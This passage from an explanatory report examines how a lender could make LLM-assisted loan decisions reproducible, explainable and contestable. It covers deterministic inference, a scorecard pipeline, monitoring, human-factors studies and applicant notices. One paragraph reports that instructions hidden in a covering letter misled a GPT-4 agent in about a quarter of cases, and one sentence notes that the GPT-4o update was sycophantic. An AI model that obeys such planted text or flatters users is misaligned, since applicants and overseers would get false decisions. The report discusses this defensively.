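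Pinning a model version works only while the provider keeps that version available. Disputes can last for years, as the Dun & Bradstreet case did, and the provider may well retire a hosted model before one is settled. The lender could negotiate access to retired versions, or choose an open model and store a copy of its parameters. The copy would give the lender control over replay, though the open model might be weaker.

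If the model uses tools, the lender must also choose between a live rerun and a controlled replay. In a live rerun, the model calls the tools again and may get today's exchange rate instead of the original one. A controlled replay uses the recorded results, but the lender then needs a rule for any call that the model didn't make the first time.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how much model outputs vary on financial tasks under fixed settings. Five models answered questions from companies' annual reports, wrote short client messages and turned questions into database queries, with each task run 16 times per setting. At a temperature of zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical output every time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, gave identical output in only 12.5% of runs on all three tasks.

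Khatchadourian and Franco's evidence doesn't support their general conclusion that small models are the right choice for regulated work and that very large ones are inherently inconsistent. They tested only one very large model, and its server software may have caused the variation. Sixteen identical runs are also compatible with a true rate of identical output as low as 81%. Their test counted any difference in wording as inconsistency, but applicants care about the decision.

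Khatchadourian's later study compared decisions and tool use separately. With the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, changed its decision in three compliance cases even though it called the same tools in the same order every time.

The number of runs matters when comparing such figures. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs all agree in only 43%. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight times, so the percentages for the two groups aren't directly comparable.

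### What identical output costs

Batch-invariant kernels keep the size of a batch from affecting the output, but they are slow. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, generating one token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. The slowdown also affects customers who don't need deterministic answers. In *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), a server running 11 requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the rate for the whole batch fell to 415.

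Two newer methods reduce this slowdown. CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and then generates all answers in a batch of fixed size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. This works because most ordinary kernels give a token the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size doesn't change. The step that took 88.4 milliseconds took 32.6 with CoRun.

LLM-42 generates text with fast ordinary kernels, then recomputes recent tokens in a fixed-size check. If a token differs, the software discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need determinism can skip the check.

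CoRun also gives each request its own seed, a number from which the software generates the random draws. A lender that recorded the seed could therefore replay a decision at temperatures above zero.

The direct test of CoRun used only 32 prompts per model and answers of at most eight tokens. Differences caused by batching often appear only after a hundred tokens or more. But Zhao and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which matched exactly. This is a much stricter check, because a rounding difference usually changes the probabilities long before it changes a word.

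The guarantee holds only if the hardware, software and division of the model among processors stay the same, so a replay in five years might require graphics processors that the lender no longer has. CoRun is also inefficient on a quiet server. It became slower than batch-invariant kernels with a single active request once the batch had more than 64 places. The lender receives about 110 applications a day, so it would do better to collect them and run them together.

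vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running LLMs, already have deterministic modes, although Gond and colleagues observe that people mostly use these modes for debugging and verification. The lender could use one with an open model on its own servers, but with a hosted model, whether it could do so would depend on what the provider offers.

### When the same score comes back

If a replay returns 57, the lender knows that its record is complete enough to reproduce the decision, but not why the model gave that score. A model can also repeat the same mistake every time, such as overlooking a deposit.

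Replay helps with counterfactual explanations. If the lender reruns the file with 800 euros more income and the same seed, and the score rises to 62, server load can't have caused the difference. But the change in income also alters the token probabilities, so the same seed may now select a different word early on and lead to a different recommendation. To learn whether more income usually helps, the lender still has to try many seeds.

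A fixed seed can also hide how arbitrary a decision was. If the applicant's file would pass with seven seeds out of ten, a system with one fixed seed may still refuse it every time and look consistent. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running important decisions several times and requiring agreement. If the lender used the median score of nine independent runs, this applicant's chance of refusal would fall from 30% to about 10%, but the lender would need nine times as much computation. The decision would be less arbitrary, though the scores would still be unexplained.

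### An LLM that reads and a scorecard that decides

The lender could instead stop asking the LLM for a judgement. In the new pipeline, the LLM only extracts named facts from the documents and gives a page reference for each. Ordinary software then applies a scorecard. For the loan of 12,000 euros, the result might look like this:

| Fact | Value | Source | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | | 67 |
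| Median monthly income | 2,000 euros | Statements, all months | +1 per 100 euros | +20 |
| Amount requested | 12,000 euros | Application form | −1 per 1,000 euros | −12 |
| Months with income below 1,500 euros | 2 | Pages 4 and 6 | −5 each | −10 |
| Monthly rent | 800 euros | Page 3 | −8 if above 750 euros | −8 |
| Gambling payments | None | | −10 if any | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **57** |

The score is again 57 and the software again refuses the loan, but the lender can now write a much better letter. It can list the points the applicant lost and the pages that show why, and add that a loan of 9,000 euros would have scored 60. One low month instead of two would have given 62, and a rent of 750 euros or less would have given 65. The lender can calculate these alternatives without rerunning the LLM, and they will be correct as long as the extracted facts are.

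This would let the lender state exactly how each fact influenced the result and what would have changed it, two of the hardest items on the legal list. The lender would also need to keep only a few facts, their sources and the version of the scorecard in the long-term record, which eases the conflict with data minimisation. The decision is still automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply. A scorecard can also be unfair, but anyone who reads its rules can see whether it deducts points for being a man.

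Applicants also have less to gain from hiding an instruction in the covering letter under this design. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hidden instructions succeeded in about a quarter of cases against an agent running GPT-4, now an old model. In the new pipeline, an instruction to recommend approval would achieve nothing, because the LLM makes no recommendation. An applicant might still get the LLM to report a false income, but the lender's software can check whether the figure appears on the cited page.

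The main drawback is that the scorecard leaves out anything without a field, such as the explanation in the applicant's letter for the two low months. The lender could send every application that scores between 55 and 59 to an employee who reads the letter. It could instead add a field for documented reasons, but each new field adds another fact that the LLM can get wrong.

Whether decisions become less accurate depends on the lender's data and scorecard. The purpose-built COMPAS score did slightly better than an early LLM on the Florida defendants, so giving up an LLM's overall judgement needn't reduce accuracy, though this is weak evidence about current models and loans. The lender could run both pipelines on loans it approved in the past and compare their scores with who repaid, but this wouldn't cover the applicants it refused.

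The benefit for consistency has more direct support. At a temperature of 0.2, four of the five models Khatchadourian and Franco tested wrote the same database query in all 16 runs, while their answers drawn from annual reports were identical in only 25% to 88% of runs. A list of extracted facts would have a strict format, as a query does. But Khatchadourian and Franco stress that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

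### When the extracted facts are wrong

Suppose the LLM overlooked a deposit of 400 euros on page 5 and recorded February's income as 1,200 euros instead of 1,600. The applicant actually had only one low month and should have scored 62. The lender's letter would describe the calculation accurately but give a false reason for the refusal. The applicant could still spot the mistake, because the letter includes a specific claim about February.

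Small error rates add up across a file. The LLM has to report 12 monthly incomes, the rent and any gambling payments, which makes 14 values. If it gets each one right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 6.8% of files will contain at least one error. That would be about 2,700 of the lender's 40,000 applications a year, though many of these errors wouldn't change the decision.

Page references are little help when the LLM misses a deposit, because it gives no reference for an entry it leaves out. Arithmetic can often reveal the omission. If the LLM has to list every transaction, the software can add the listed deposits to the opening balance, subtract the payments and compare the result with the closing balance on the statement. For February, an opening balance of 900 euros plus 1,200 in deposits minus 1,500 in payments gives 600. The statement shows 1,000, so 400 euros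 are missing from the list, and the software can send the file to an employee.

This check can't find a wrong label. If the LLM labels a loan repayment on page 7 as a gambling payment, the balances still match. An applicant who asked for 9,000 euros would fall from 60 points to 50 and lose the loan. Running the extraction twice may reveal the error if the LLM makes it only sometimes, but not if the bank's layout causes the error every time. The lender still couldn't explain why the LLM misread the entry, but the applicant could use page 7 to prove that it did, which may be enough to overturn the refusal.

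### Releasing and monitoring a new version

After any change to the model, prompt, scorecard or software, the lender should repeat its tests before using the new version to make decisions. With the new pipeline, the lender can compare the extracted facts with facts that employees have checked by hand. Khatchadourian advises specifying in advance which decisions should stay the same and which may change. Otherwise, the lender may be tempted to explain away every difference.

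The lender could next run the new version on live applications while the old one still makes the decisions. This tests the new version on current documents without putting applicants at risk. The lender could then let it decide 5% of applications, and later all of them. Syed and colleagues propose a similar sequence for AI agents, with six phases from specification to monitoring and a decision at each phase about whether to proceed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their sequence empirically.

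Using a new version on only 5% of applications at first limits the harm it can do, but is a slow way to find rare errors. The lender handles about 770 applications a week, so 5% is about 38. If a faulty version misread one file in ten, it would affect about 4 applicants in the first week instead of 77. But if the error occurred in one file in 100, the lender would need about eight weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. The lender also has to check the right thing. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on real users first, and the ratings it relied on looked good even though the update was sycophantic.

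Once the new version is in full use, employees could check a random sample of 50 files a week. Suppose that 1% of files normally contain an extraction error and that the lender raises an alarm when a sample contains three or more:

| True share of files with an error | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 1.4% |
| 2% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 89% |

The alarm would probably catch a serious failure within a week, with a false alarm only about once every 70 weeks. But it would take about three months on average to detect that the error rate had doubled. A larger sample would make detection faster but take more working hours. Automatic checks can cover every file with little work, so the lender could also track how many files fail the balance check, separately for each bank. A new bank whose statements the LLM misreads might then stand out within days, unless the errors are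 wrong labels.

An alarm is most useful if the lender can quickly return to the previous version. To do that, the lender must have kept the old prompt, software and scorecard, and the old model must still be available. Returning to the previous version protects new applicants but doesn't help those already refused. If the faulty version was in full use for three weeks, it handled about 2,300 applications. The decision records would show which ones, so the lender could run them again and reopen the refusals that no longer hold.

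## Studies with people, and what they imply for interfaces

A letter that cites February's income and the page it came from helps only if the applicant notices a mistake and knows what to do about it. Experiments can measure whether applicants and the employees who review their cases can do both.

### Spotting a wrong credit decision

*Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports an online experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). People judged whether credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm were wrong, after seeing different kinds of explanation. Some errors came from incorrect data and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic. The FCA found that the kind of explanation significantly changed how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error.

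*FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from the Australian finance industry body AFIA, reports that simply listing the data the algorithm had used made incorrect data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic. The first result is a problem for a lender that hopes applicants will correct its mistakes. Perhaps a wrong figure is less noticeable in a long list.

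Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that participants welcomed extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm. A lender that only asked applicants whether they liked a notice could therefore choose one that hides errors. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives a baseline of 87.5% correct judgements in a simpler pre-test. If accuracy in the main experiment started near that level, explanations could have lowered it much more than they could have raised it.

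Research on counterfactuals also finds that understanding and satisfaction don't always increase together. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but didn't help people predict the system's decisions much better than simpler explanations did. In another study, by Wang and Yin, counterfactuals improved people's predictions but didn't reliably raise their confidence.

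An explanation can lead to a useful next step only if such a step exists. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calculated whether one existed for applicants assessed by credit models, without testing any people. In one example, 22.2% of the applicants the model refused had a fixed prediction, so nothing they could change would have led to approval. Telling these applicants which factors counted most would only have misled them.

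### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented LLM called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers produced the explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, so those for wrong answers were fluent arguments for a false conclusion.

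Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a smaller experiment with 25 high-school graduates in each of five groups. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were wrong, and the problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
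|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| | Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |

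In the larger study, explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they evidently couldn't tell good arguments from bad. Explanations also made people less likely to ask questions. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, the share who would have asked a follow-up question fell from 65.3% without an explanation to 27.6% with one. If a letter explaining a loan refusal has the same effect, applicants with good grounds for complaint may never complain.

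Sources worked better, although participants opened a link in only about 28% of cases and still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit. People were more sceptical when an explanation contradicted itself. The wrong answer about Brazil, for instance, gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Acceptance rates for wrong answers were high partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates.

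Palod and colleagues claim that only explanations giving arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right from wrong. But in their data, people who saw a summary of the chain of thought also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. With about 100 wrong answers per group, the fall in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could also be due to chance. Showing people both sides is promising, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

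A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. Yet in 83.0% of cases participants found them helpful for understanding how it did so, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's actual chain of thought. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. An applicant also sees only one letter, so their satisfaction with it is no evidence that it is true.

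### Employees who decide about loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to act as lenders. After eight practice loans with feedback, each person approved or refused eight more. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, with its confidence and accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar past cases, the weight of each factor, a rule, or a counterfactual. The AI was a conventional model, not an LLM.

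Factor weights, the kind of explanation that SHAP produces, didn't significantly improve people's decisions in the planned test. Counterfactuals also missed the study's strict threshold (p = 0.015, with 0.01 required), though an unplanned analysis afterwards found a benefit. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than factor weights, so ease of understanding would have been a poor guide to which explanation was more useful.

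The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people followed a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when confidence was high, so someone who followed half of the low-confidence predictions would follow about 77% of the high-confidence ones. This was partly sensible, because people also made more accurate decisions when confidence was high. But an LLM's stated confidence is usually poorly calibrated, so an employee who trusted it in the same way could easily make mistakes.

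These findings are relevant to the guidance on human intervention that the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in July 2025. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority says an employee's involvement must contribute meaningfully to the decision, not just be symbolic. Time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance offers examples and questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance.

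According to a document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, officials must also know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. Even large organisations can struggle to show this. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged the regulator's concern that it sometimes lacked meaningful human intervention after an automated selection, or couldn't yet demonstrate it.

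The guidance rightly treats unclear systems as a risk, but the experiments suggest that a very clear system can also lead to errors. An employee may fully understand a fluent recommendation with a high confidence score and still approve it when it is wrong. Training staff to understand the system therefore isn't enough, and the lender also has to decide what they see first.

### Rights that people don't know they have

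Applicants can ask for human intervention only if they know they can. In April 2025, the research firm Invior invited 10,000 members of a citizens' panel to take a survey for the Dutch authority, and 1,480 completed it. The authority published the survey on 21 April 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Of the respondents, 89% knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data, but 37% didn't know about the right to human intervention in automated decisions.

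The true share of people unaware of the right is probably higher. The survey also listed an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it existed, so some people who ticked the real right were presumably guessing too. Only 15% of those invited took part, and people who answer a long questionnaire about algorithms may know more about them than most.

Nineteen per cent of respondents said that an organisation had made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain it. The question didn't specify automated decisions, although PPC Land at one point describes them that way. Of these respondents, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% contacted the authority and 39% made no complaint. The most common reasons for not complaining were not knowing that they could (31%) and not knowing where or how (27%). A short notice telling people that they can complain, and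 where and how to do it, can fix both problems.

### A notice for the applicant

Suppose the lender has adopted the pipeline in which an LLM only extracts facts and a scorecard decides. The first page of its notice could read:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 12,000 euros. Our software made this decision, and no employee has read your application. You scored 57 points, and you need at least 60 for a loan.
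>
> We'd like you to check these three facts, which lowered your score the most:
>
> - You asked for 12,000 euros (application form). This took off 12 points.
> - Your income was below 1,500 euros in two months: 1,200 euros in February (bank statements, page 4) and 1,350 euros in March (page 6). This took off 10 points.
> - Your rent is 800 euros a month (page 3). This took off 8 points.
>
> If one of these facts is wrong, you can tell us which. For example, if your income in February was 1,500 euros or more, you have at least 62 points and we will approve the loan.
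>
> If the facts are right, we will approve a loan of 9,000 euros or less, as long as you ask by 30 June and your income and rent stay the same. We will use the facts above, so you don't need to send your statements again.
>
> An AI system read your statements, and it can make mistakes. We checked that the amounts add up, but we don't know whether it labelled every payment correctly. It may have mistaken a customer's payment for a transfer from your own savings. Your score also doesn't take into account the reasons you gave for the two low months.
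>
> You have the right to ask a person to decide again. You can reply to this letter or call Anna de Vries on the number above. She will read your letter and statements, and she can approve the loan. You can send more documents, but you don't have to. She will answer within 10 working days and give you her own reasons. You can also complain to the data protection authority.
>
> The next page shows every fact we used and all our scoring rules.

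The notice has two layers because of the FCA's result. A complete list of data may make it harder for people to spot a wrong figure but easier to see a flawed rule, so the lender asks about three facts on the first page and gives the full scorecard on the second. The lender should test whether three facts are easier to check than a complete list, since this is a guess.

The page numbers let the applicant check the claims. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the term "explanation without evidence" for cases where people can't do this, such as when a lender tells someone they have an "insufficient credit history" and they have no way to verify it. The survey report describes a Dutch man who never received an invitation from a housing system to view a property. He asked for his data and discovered that the system had miscalculated his income. Similarly, our applicant could point to the deposit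 on page 5 if the LLM had overlooked it.

Correcting the February data is a way to contest the decision, while asking for a smaller loan is recourse, which means changing one's own situation to get a better result next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes this distinction and points out that researchers have paid much more attention to recourse. A lender that only suggested borrowing 9,000 euros would be asking the applicant to adapt to what may be the lender's own mistake.

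The offer of 9,000 euros states its conditions because people tend to assume that a counterfactual guarantees more than it does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine an applicant who learns that she needs 10,000 dollars more in her account. She saves for two years, assuming that the target will still be valid when she is older and that saving more than the target can't hurt. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. Günther and colleagues propose a card listing which changes leave the advice valid and which may invalidate it. They also cite evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand when the counterfactuals cover a range, which is a reason to write "9,000 euros or less". The lender can guarantee the result here because it has promised to reuse the same facts. If the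 LLM read the statements again, it might extract different facts.

The applicant can use the paragraph about possible mistakes to challenge the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that a model's uncertainty about a decision can help someone argue for overturning it, even though it doesn't explain the decision. This would matter even more if the LLM still produced the score, because the lender could then tell the applicant how often the unchanged file passed.

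The survey is the main reason to name a person and state the right in full. Telling the applicant only that humans supervise the system would probably achieve less. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which people saw the procedure as fairer when they could contest a decision, while human oversight had no detectable effect. But the legal test is not whether the procedure seems fair, so Anna de Vries also needs the authority to approve the loan.

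### A screen for the reviewer

When the applicant calls, Anna de Vries should see the covering letter and bank statements before she sees the 57 or any recommendation. The screen would ask her to record each month's income, any explanation for the low months and a provisional decision. It would then show the scorecard's result and mark where her figures differ from the LLM's. She could change her mind, but the record would keep both decisions.

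Several findings point towards this order. Explanations made people accept more wrong answers, and high confidence made them follow the AI more often. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources without an explanation led to the fewest wrong answers. Most participants didn't open the links, so the screen should show the bank statement itself, not a link to it. But none of these experiments compared the two orders directly. Cau and Spano describe earlier studies in which people decided alone before seeing AI advice, or saw an explanation without a recommendation. In a nutrition study of the second kind, people who enjoy demanding thinking learned more from this approach. Some of the lender's employees may therefore benefit less than others.

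She will also know that the software refused the loan, because otherwise the applicant wouldn't be calling. The lender could hide this from her by giving her a mix of contested refusals and approved applications to decide.

The lender could compare how many planted errors its employees find when they see the recommendation first and when they see the evidence first. If they find 50% with the recommendation first and 70% with the evidence first, the lender would need a little over 90 planted errors for each order to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. It should also give employees as much time as they would have on a normal day, since the Dutch guidance warns about time pressure.

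### From paid participants to real applicants

Nobody in these experiments had a real loan at stake. Kim and colleagues paid people 3.75 dollars to answer trivia questions, and Cau and Spano's participants earned an extra 12 pence for each loan they judged correctly. A person who needs 12,000 euros may study the notice far more carefully, or may be too discouraged to read past the first sentence. The participants who played loan officers also had very little lending experience, so trained staff may behave differently.

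Actual appeals are harder to study. The Dutch survey relies on what people remember. *Beyond Explanation* classified 168 cases that reached the courts, but people who sue are a small and unusual group. The lender could learn more from its own refusals by sending the new notice to a randomly chosen half of refused applicants and the old one to the rest.

It shouldn't judge the result by the number of complaints. Fewer complaints might mean that the notice is clearer, or that it persuades people to accept mistakes, as the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment did. A better measure compares the number of wrong refusals that applicants get reversed with the number that remain. To estimate how many remain, employees would have to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody contested. If they checked 400 for each notice and found 12 mistakes with the new one and 30 with the old, the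 new notice would be helping people object when they have good reason to.
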